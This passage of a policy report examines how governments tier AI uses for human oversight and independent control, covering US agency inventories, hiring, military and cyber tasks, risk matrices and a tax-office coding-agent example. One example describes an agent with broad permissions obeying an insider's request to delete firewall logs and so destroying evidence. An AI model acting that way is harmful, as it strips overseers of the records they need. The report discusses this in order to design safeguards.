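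Faster action can also protect civilians, because a crew that hesitates may let a missile hit a town. Tired soldiers misidentify targets too. The White House argues in NSPM-11 that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. That may be true of some systems, but a military would have to show it by comparing people and machines on the same cases.

However, a fast system can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices, and an enemy can learn what triggers it. Two automated defences could also react to each other and turn a false alarm into a battle. Gallego's concern about rushed testing is therefore reasonable, and the Pentagon's checks already look stretched. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. NPR reports that three of them did not know whether their project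 would have continuous monitoring after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's responsible-AI principles. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. But the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

The argument that AI must act because human approval takes too long is strongest where waiting would make the action useless and a mistake is easy to undo, as with isolating a laptop from a network. It is still strong for missile defence, where either a mistake or a delay may be fatal. It is weak for strikes on buildings, which can usually wait half an hour for a second check. A commander may want to hit hundreds of buildings at once to prevent retaliation, but staff can check the target list beforehand.

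### Who controls the software

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which national security staff depend. This requirement for independent control is the same for software used in a missile battery as for software for planning maintenance. Agencies may meet it "through contractual clauses or other means". A contractual clause would be too weak for the missile battery, because the company could still break the contract and switch the system off. The military should run that software on its own equipment, without a connection to the provider. A contract and a tested second supplier would probably be enough for maintenance planning.

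CSIS argues that the US military should own the software that directs its drones, while private companies build it. Ownership would make it easier to replace one company's drones or AI model with another's, provided the military had engineers to maintain the software.

Updates are a particular problem for security tools, which need them often and usually have access to nearly every machine. An agency can accept new threat information daily but test any change to the AI model or its permissions before installing it. The faulty CrowdStrike file was a routine content update, so even routine updates should reach a few machines before the rest.

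### A placement for cyber and military tasks

| Task | Human oversight | Independent control |
|---|---|---|
| **Sorting alerts** | Staged attacks and samples of closed alerts | Moderate; high for classified networks |
| **Isolating a machine** | Automatic within limits; approval for critical servers | High |
| **Patching** | Automatic in stages; approval for critical services and control systems | High |
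| **Counter-attack** | A person approves each one | Very high |
| **Logistics** | Staff watch results; mechanics keep safety inspections | Moderate to high |
| **Intelligence analysis** | An analyst checks the sources | Very high |
| **Recommending targets** | Two people check current evidence | Very high |
| **Weapon release against people or buildings** | A person approves each attack | Very high |
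| **Missile defence** | Limits set in advance; an operator can stop it | Very high |

Few countries can meet the requirements in the last column by themselves. A small state that buys missile defences from an ally will probably never control how the maker trains the software. It can still insist that the system works without a connection to the maker, that its own officers set the limits, and that it holds enough spare parts to keep the system running during a dispute. Those conditions would keep a foreign government from switching off its defences during an attack, though they would not let the state improve the software.

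## Do agencies classify their own uses as the rules intend?

A rule that two people must check each target has no effect if the military puts its targeting software in a lower tier. US and Canadian agencies normally choose the tier for their own uses, and in the EU the provider makes the first classification. All of them can save time and money by choosing a lower tier. The best evidence of how they choose comes from the inventories of AI uses that US federal agencies publish each year.

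### The 2025 US inventories

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than for 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total excludes intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, which counted 378 of its own, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2025, agencies marked 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024 they had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the two older strict categories, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They exempted another 110 uses in 2025, about one for every four they marked high-impact. Agencies had placed each exempted use in a presumed high-impact category, then decided that it did not meet the definition.

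The share of uses classified as high-impact fell partly because NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, so the fall does not prove that agencies are misclassifying their AI. NASA's inventory grew mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the government-wide share would be about 14%, which is still below the earlier share.

The differences between agencies are harder to explain. Government Executive (2026) counts 215 high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), almost half the national total. High-impact uses make up 59% of the VA's inventory, compared with 36% of the Justice Department's and 23% of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) marked two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are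 ‘high impact’*, although OMB's definition expressly covers human health.

HHS flagged four uses in 2024 but lists none of them as high-impact in 2025. One is a tool that extracts details about parents from notices about children whom border officers have separated from them. HHS exempted it because it only extracts data, which is reasonable if staff check the notices themselves. HHS's classification of a planned tool for nursing scholarships is harder to defend. The tool would read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring", yet HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact. OMB's definition includes access to education, and a low first score could easily determine how carefully anyone reads the essay.

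Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies put in a strict category in 2024, 175 kept a strict label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Only eight uses gained a strict label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

### What was in place in April 2026

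FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the 3 April deadline for the minimum practices and describes their answers and updated inventories in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The VA had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and taken four others out of service. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. HHS, DHS and the departments of Justice, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update.

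FedScoop later reported that DHS published its update months late. It has more than 50 high-impact uses, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph someone and search a database for a match.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label, so the duties no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two office assistants based on Microsoft's Copilot. These changes may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom used to make decisions about people. But when an agency changes a label just as a deadline arrives, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding work.

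Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It published this figure on 15 April, so the figure probably does not include the VA's update. An empty field does not prove that an agency skipped a test, but nobody outside the agency can confirm that the test took place.

Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classified it as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver. Agencies have good reason to prefer exemptions, which remove all seven practices at once and do not need the chief AI officer's approval.

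Agencies asked for relief more openly under the previous rules. In 2024, OMB gave one-year extensions to 206 uses that did not yet meet the requirements, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*.

### What auditors found

GAO and inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have found several cases in which agencies left AI uses out of their inventories.

The clearest dispute over a label comes from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which had reported no high-impact uses. In September 2026 its inspector general examined a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB presumes that fraud detection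 in government services is high-impact, so the inspector general has the better case. Managers could have accepted the label and tried to use OMB's exception for small pilots.

*Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that DHS at first left 66 uses out of its reporting, including facial recognition at its immigration enforcement agency. GAO found that the IRS, the tax authority, had omitted several AI tools that it had hired contractors to provide for building criminal cases. Law enforcement uses like these are among the most likely to belong in the strict tier, so omitting them makes the high-impact share look lower than it is.

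### The August 2026 hiring memo

On 27 August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, advised agencies on classifying AI in hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM explained that it wanted to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average, and thought agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. In that case, OPM says, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. OPM accepts that a person's sign-off alone is not enough, and gives examples of cases where the exemption would not apply.

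| AI use in hiring | OPM's usual view | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting job announcements** | Not high-impact | An official adopts the draft without a substantive, documented review |
| **Checking résumés against minimum qualifications** | Presumed high-impact, but typically exempt | Officials approve the AI's answers without reviewing the applicant's documents |
| **Recommending whom to reject or refer** | Presumed high-impact, but typically exempt | The official's reasons only repeat the AI's |
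| **Scoring and ranking applicants** | Presumed high-impact, but typically exempt | Nobody can trace a score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers |
| **Analysing past hiring overall** | Not high-impact | Someone uses the analysis for a decision about an individual, which needs its own assessment |

M-25-21 gives this reading some support, because even its presumption about pre-employment screening depends on the "principal basis" test. If an official would have rejected an applicant after reading the application alone, the application can fairly be called the basis for the rejection.

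The opposite reading relies on the word "a" in "a principal basis". A decision can have more than one, so the AI's score may still be a principal basis even when an official does their own review. Just Security argues that a principal basis need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. OMB also counts risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision, which supports this reading but does not settle the matter, because that passage explains what risk means rather than defining the high-impact category.

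Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he pointed out that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards.

OPM's reading is hard to apply because of the time an agency hopes to save. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application, or 100 hours in all. With AI summaries, the official takes three minutes each, or 20 hours. Some of the saving comes from finding the right page faster, but much of it probably comes from not reading the rest. OPM's conditions require the official to consider the entire package, which would save much less time. An official who considers only part of it should treat the use as high-impact.

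If an AI ranks the applications and the official reads only the 40 with the highest scores, the other 360 people lose their chance at the job solely because of the AI's score. A traceable score would let the official explain those rejections, but nobody would have reviewed them independently.

An agency needs tests and monitoring to find out whether officials really review applications independently, but these are among the duties that an exemption removes. OPM partly deals with this by asking for sampling when AI checks eligibility, and its model wording commits the agency to revisit an exemption if audits show that the review is not working. But an official can complete most of an exemption by filling in blanks in the same model wording.

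OPM's view is convincing for job announcements and overall statistics. For scoring and ranking, an agency should keep the high-impact label until it has planted errors in some test applications and shown that its officials catch them. The memo allows this because OPM's assessments are not official OMB determinations, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

### Unclear wording, incentives and too few staff

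These three causes produce different evidence. If the wording is unclear, careful readers should disagree about it, and they often do. Even Brookings describes OMB's test as "the principal basis", though OMB wrote "a principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be clearer but would cover many more uses, perhaps including a spelling checker for refusal letters.

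The EU categories have also been hard to apply. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under a draft of the AI Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not decide on the other 40%. The final Act and the Commission's draft guidelines are more detailed, so the undecided share may be lower now. The study did not measure whether different people would classify the same system the same way. A government could test that cheaply by asking ten officials to classify the same 50 systems from written descriptions and comparing their answers.

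The 32 downgrades and eight upgrades suggest that incentives matter as well as wording, since unclear wording alone should produce roughly as many mistakes in each direction. However, the rules changed between the two years, and some of the downgrades may be correct. An agency that chooses the higher label takes on seven duties and may have to switch the AI off, while one that wrongly chooses the lower label faces little risk unless an auditor checks. Agencies do not always act on this incentive, as the VA still labelled 215 uses high-impact.

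A lack of staff explains missing entries and empty fields better than it explains exemptions, because an exemption requires someone to write a reason, while an overworked office can leave out a use without deciding to. GAO reports that the SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, and that officials could not determine why earlier ones had not appeared, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. Brookings found only 160 full-time federal job listings since the start of 2025 that explicitly required AI expertise. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with few resources may struggle to build safeguards, including some agencies whose tools most affect people on low incomes.

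### What publication, review and central control have achieved

Publishing the labels has helped outsiders find suspicious ones but has done less to get them corrected. Reporters could see that HHS had downgraded its uses, but the department did not answer their questions. HHS's explanations for exempting a use are about two sentences long, according to Anex-Ries, which is too short for anyone to check the reasoning.

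Canada requires departments to publish their impact assessments. In spring 2024 only about 20 were public, while a register compiled at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal. Many of those tools make no decisions about clients and so need no assessment, but the gap makes it hard to know whether departments have assessed every tool that needs one. Published assessments let people compare a tool's score with how it is used. Canada's immigration department rated its tool for sorting overseas visitor visa applications at Level II, which permits automated refusals, but the department leaves refusals to officers.

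Independent review has a better record, at least on completeness. In 2024 GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses in DHS's inventory was not AI. The department's inspector general reported the 66 missing uses a year later. By February 2026 GAO had found that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. The entries still included little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. At the SBA, managers agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but this does not commit them to relabeling the fraud pilot.

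Central control has weakened. In 2024, agencies needed OMB's approval for extensions, but now their own chief AI officers grant waivers. These officers can also overrule exemptions, but they work for the agencies that want to use the AI. OMB can ask to see exemptions, but M-25-21 does not expressly let it reverse them. By contrast, the proposed cloud law would let the European Commission correct a country's choice of sovereignty level.

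Checking the labels centrally would take few people. One auditor spending two days on each of the 110 exemptions would need 220 working days, or about a year. The auditor could also check a random 300 of the roughly 3,000 uses with neither a high-impact label nor an exemption. If 15 of those belonged in the strict tier, about 150 of the 3,000 probably would. Neither check would find uses missing from the inventories, so auditors would also need to compare the inventories with agencies' software contracts.

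## How can oversight and independent control be set together?

An auditor needs a rule to check an agency's tiers against, but existing rules rarely set human oversight and independent control together. The US and Canadian rules deal mostly with oversight, and the EU's proposed cloud law deals with foreign control. In that proposal, the European Commission wants "highly critical" public uses to run on sovereign services by 2035. These are uses of particular systemic importance that support essential functions or involve sensitive data. A benefits agency could meet that target and still use a model that wrongly refuses thousands of claims.

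### What the published proposals add

Several researchers have proposed schemes with more than one scale, but most of these schemes deal mainly with oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate how much an AI's output influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The harm rating reflects how severe and how likely the harm is, and whether anyone would notice the error in time. A three-by-three matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level, which determines the form of oversight. For example, a bank's loan model rates high on both, so a loan officer makes the final decision. A clinic's appointment scheduler rates medium on influence and low on harm, so staff only monitor it.

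Asking whether anyone would notice an error is useful, because a missed appointment soon becomes obvious but a wrong eligibility score may not. But Kandikatla and Radeljić ignore how fast a system must act, and would have a person confirm or control even collision avoidance in a self-driving car. They illustrate the framework with three cases but do not test it in the field.

Xavier's framework, which includes reversibility and automatic triggers, also considers the importance of the sector and lists growing dependence on AI as a separate risk. These two factors come close to covering independent control, but the framework has no levels for it and has not been tested.

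Two schemes from 2026 cover AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. In the paper's illustrative scoring, a typical decision-support system averaged 1.42 but was placed in the top tier because it had access to regulated data.

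This rule prevents an average from hiding a serious risk, but it can also put many agents in the top tier. Four of the seven types of agent ended up there, and none in the bottom tier. The scores are also open to dispute. Agents that carry out payments received a 1 for "action authority", the score for read-only or advisory systems, although full authority to execute transactions is supposed to score 3.

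*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) classifies each coding task instead of the whole agent. This makes sense because the same agent might correct a spelling mistake on a staff web page and then edit a tax formula. Tasks that affect a strategic function, such as a bank's credit approvals, need a person's approval before the agent writes any code and again before installation. Minor internal tasks need neither approval. When the classification is uncertain, the task is meant to go to the strictest tier.

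The order of Kang's rules partly defeats that aim. The rules assign a customer-facing task to the middle tier before checking for uncertainty or a direct link to a strategic function. An internal task with such a link goes to the strictest tier, so making the same task customer-facing would reduce its oversight. Applying every rule and using the strictest resulting tier would solve this.

Kang would also let tasks move to a lower tier after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if the compliance team agrees and the agent meets some other conditions. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would also relax oversight as an agent's performance improves. But 20 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%, which is far too weak a guarantee for software that calculates people's taxes. Kang has no data from real deployments.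 The lifecycle framework in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) requires formal safety analysis and independent attack tests for the most critical uses, but it is also unvalidated.

The proposal that comes closest to joining the two requirements is in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026), which compares guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Wang concludes that providers should be able to hold back dangerous models, but that the organisation using an AI should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. Although the provider knows the model best, it does not know the local law or bear the consequences of the action, which Wang calls "authority without consequence". The argument is persuasive for benefit decisions, but the right to decide gives an agency little control if its provider can switch the service off.

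### Why multiplying scores misleads

A common way to combine several ratings is to multiply them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) describes a method of this kind:

risk = criticality × machine autonomy × permissions × impact

A low-risk content helper scores 1, and an agent that can change access rules in a live system scores 48. The Alliance considers it an advantage that a small improvement in one factor can greatly reduce the total. But if an agency adds an approval step and the rating for machine autonomy falls from 2 to 1, the score halves even if the approver never reads what they approve.

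Multiplying likelihood and severity scores can also rank risks wrongly. Suppose an agency scores each from 1 to 4. Use A has a 2% chance of harming 10,000 people, and use B has a 40% chance of harming 100.

| Use | Expected number harmed | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2% × 10,000 = 200 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **B** | 40% × 100 = 40 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A's expected harm is five times as great as B's, but B ranks higher because the scores shrink the differences between the two uses. A could harm 100 times as many people as B, but its severity score is only twice as high.

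*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) identifies this as one of the flaws in tables that combine ratings for frequency and severity. Cox showed that such tables can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that typical tables may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more severe harms are also rarer, the results can be worse than random.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) checked this with Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were rarer. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones, and put risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented data points. But its "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that risk matrices should inform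 decisions but not drive them.

In government AI, the worst failures are probably also the rarest, because agencies guard hardest against them. This is the pattern that worried Cox. An agency with good estimates of the probability of failure and the number of people affected can still multiply the two, as in the calculation for A and B, but for most uses of AI it will not have those estimates.

### A procedure for setting both levels

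The procedure below is an illustration that combines parts of existing rules, and nobody has tested it. It uses four levels.

| Level | Harm | Minimum oversight | Minimum independent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Inconvenience that staff can soon correct | Occasional checks | An ordinary contract |
| **Moderate** | Losses that the agency can make good | Regular samples, and a way to appeal or correct errors | Notice of model changes, and data the agency can move elsewhere |
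| **High** | Lasting harm to individuals, or failure of an essential service | A trained person approves harmful actions, or sets limits beforehand if there is no time | The agency decides when to change versions and can continue without the provider |
| **Very high** | Deaths, or lasting damage to security or to much of the population | Two people check, or senior officials approve the limits and an operator can stop the system | The system runs without the provider, beyond the reach of foreign orders |

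After confirming that the law allows the use, the agency follows six steps:

1. Rate the harm from wrong output, loss of service, outside interference and misuse of permissions.
2. Turn each rating into a minimum. Wrong output and misuse of permissions set minimums for oversight, and loss of service sets one for independent control. Outside interference always counts towards independent control, and also counts towards oversight if the outsider could steer the AI as well as read its data.
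3. Take the highest minimum for oversight and, separately, the highest for independent control.
4. Check a central list for other important services that depend on the same model, cloud or provider. If they could all fail together, require a separate backup or raise the level of independent control.
5. Name the fallback, and record how soon it can start and how long it can last.
6. List the events that reopen the decision, such as a new model, a new permission or a serious incident.

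The procedure takes the highest-rating rule from FIPS 199, the separate minimums from the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, and the idea of a central list from DORA.

An agency can lower a rating by removing a permission, but not through consultation or paperwork. If it does not know an answer, it uses the highest plausible rating until it finds out.

### Example: updating tax-office software

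Suppose a tax office wants an AI agent to update the software that calculates income tax. In the first design, the agent can read live taxpayer records, edit the software and install its changes overnight.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes how a similar agent could go wrong. A company gives an agent broad access so it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the company loses evidence of what happened on its network.

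The tax office therefore changes the design so that the agent works on a copy of the software with invented taxpayers and cannot install anything, edit its logs or change its own permissions.

| Harm | First design | New design | Main reason for the new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong output** | High | High | A faulty formula could send wrong bills to thousands of people |
| **Loss of service** | Moderate | Moderate | Programmers can take over, but might miss a tax deadline |
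| **Outside interference** | Very high | High | An outsider could still plant a hidden flaw, but can no longer get taxpayers' records through the agent |
| **Misuse of permissions** | Very high | High | A harmful change could still get past a reviewer |
| **Oversight** | **Very high** | **High** | |
| **Independent control** | **Very high** | **High** | |

A programmer who did not request the change must approve it before installation. The office can also run a million of last year's returns through the old and new versions. If anyone's bill changes without a change in the law, the installation stops until someone explains the difference. For independent control, the office keeps a fixed copy of the model on its own servers and tests each new version before using it.

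The central list shows that the benefits ministry uses the same model as the tax office to recommend decisions on claims. A shared flaw could disrupt both services at once, so the tax office tests a different model as its backup. If an update fails, staff reinstall the previous version within an hour. Programmers could write updates by hand for about three months, but not in the weeks before a new tax year, so the office does not change models during those weeks.

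The decision should be reconsidered whenever the agent gets a new permission or a new model, or tries to reach the live database. An attempt to reach the database should also automatically restrict the agent's permissions. The Directorate and its partners recommend such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. They also want a person to approve actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as "deletion of critical records" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

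The guide's advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks clearly rules out the first design and arguably the second. A cautious tax office would start the agent on staff web pages and let it work on tax formulas only if its earlier changes had proved reliable.

### Benefits, courts, cyber defence and the military

The table applies the same levels to the main tasks in these four areas.

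| Task | Oversight | Independent control | Fallback | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits: general questions** | Low | Low | Telephone line | People must use it to apply |
| **Benefits: flagging claims while payments continue** | Moderate | Moderate | Random checks | A flag starts to suspend payments |
| **Benefits: granting clear claims** | Moderate | Moderate to high | Last month's payment list; caseworkers for new claims | Grants exceed the weekly cap |
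| **Benefits: recommending refusals** | High | Moderate to high | Caseworkers, then a tested second model | The refusal rate jumps |
| **Courts: transcription** | Moderate | Moderate; high for closed hearings | The recording | The court relies on the text alone |
| **Courts: scoring defendants** | High | High | The judge decides without a score | The developer changes the formula |
| **Courts: drafting rulings** | Very high | Very high | The judge writes the ruling | A ministry gains access to the system |
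| **Cyber: sorting alerts** | Moderate | Moderate; high for classified networks | Fixed rules and duty analysts | The AI misses a staged attack |
| **Cyber: isolating laptops** | Moderate | High | Staff disconnect machines | The AI can reach critical servers |
| **Cyber: counter-attack** | Very high | Very high | Block traffic at the agency's border | A new kind of target |
| **Military: logistics** | Moderate | Moderate to high | Regular inspections | Mechanics inspect less often |
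| **Military: intelligence analysis** | High | Very high | Analysts read the sources | Summaries lose dates or doubts |
| **Military: recommending targets** | Very high | Very high | Officers compile the list | A strike hits the wrong place |
| **Military: missile defence** | Very high, through limits set in advance | Very high | Another battery | New software or a new target type |

In the court rows, independent control means control by the judiciary. Hogan Lovells notes that defence and national security work may fall in level 4 of the EU proposal after a risk assessment, so the proposal could lead to a similar result for the military.

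The levels of oversight and independent control are often the same, because an AI that could badly harm people is also an attractive target for outsiders. But a single tier for both would fail in some cases, either by requiring a person to approve each laptop's isolation or by leaving intelligence files with a provider that a foreign state could compel to hand them over.

### Cost and delay

Rating uses is fairly cheap. If an agency spends an hour on each of 200 uses, then five more eight-hour days on each of the 40 that look serious, the work takes 1,800 hours, or a little more than one full-time job for a year. The safeguards cost far more, especially second providers and secure servers. A small council might have to share them with its neighbours, reduce the AI's permissions, or do without AI for its most critical work.

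Delay is harder to estimate. Kang calculates that tiered oversight would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of coding agents working without it. These figures come from a model that assumes at least 60% of tasks belong in the lightest tier. A tax office might have only 20% of its tasks in that tier, 30% in the middle tier and 50% in the strictest. By Kang's middle estimates for each tier, it would keep about 73% of the speed. That slowdown is probably acceptable for a change to a tax formula, but a week's delay in closing a security hole could do more harm than a hasty repair. An agency needs an emergency route in which a named official allows a limited change at once and staff complete the review within days.

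### False precision

A four-level scale can make guesses look like measurements. Cox warned that different people may give the same risk opposite ratings, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective. Using the highest rating also makes a single mistake matter more than averaging the ratings would. If officials rate each harm too high 10% of the time, independently, at least one of the four ratings will be too high in about 34% of assessments. Not every mistake would change the result, but over time too many uses could end up in the upper tiers.

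Liu and colleagues discuss a related objection to their own rule, which is that a strict tier might have discouraged Britain's health service from adopting software that listens to medical appointments. The health service adopted it despite its high-risk features, and they say it has greatly improved clinical efficiency. They reply that identifying a serious risk early gives developers time to build safeguards, which is reasonable as long as the tier does not amount to a ban.

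Agencies can limit false precision by having two people rate each use separately. A rater who gives a high rating should describe who would be harmed and how the AI's actual access would make that possible. If the raters still disagree, the agency can apply the higher rating for now and record the disagreement, which is more informative than a fractional score.

### A weaker model for the sake of control

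Strict independent control may force an agency to use a less accurate model. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. A foreign provider's model is wrong on 2% of them, and a model the office can run itself is wrong on 4%. Choosing the second model would add 2,000 wrong recommendations a year. If the foreign model became unavailable for six months, and caseworkers could handle three-quarters of the claims by hand, a backlog of about 12,500 claims would build up. The backlogged claims would outnumber the extra errors only if such outages happened more often than about once every six years. Even then, the extra errors might do more harm, because a wrong refusal is usually worse than a late decision.

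The office can use the more accurate model every day and keep the other tested and ready on its own machines. It then accepts the higher error rate only while the first model is unavailable. This lets the office continue without the provider, but it has to maintain two systems.

That arrangement does not work when the main danger is an outsider reading the data, because the files would pass through the foreign AI service every day. A foreign ministry indexing secret cables may have to accept the weaker model and a slower search. For an AI that recommends military targets, neither a less accurate model nor one that a foreign state could steer is acceptable. If no available model is both accurate enough and under the military's control, officers should choose the targets without AI.
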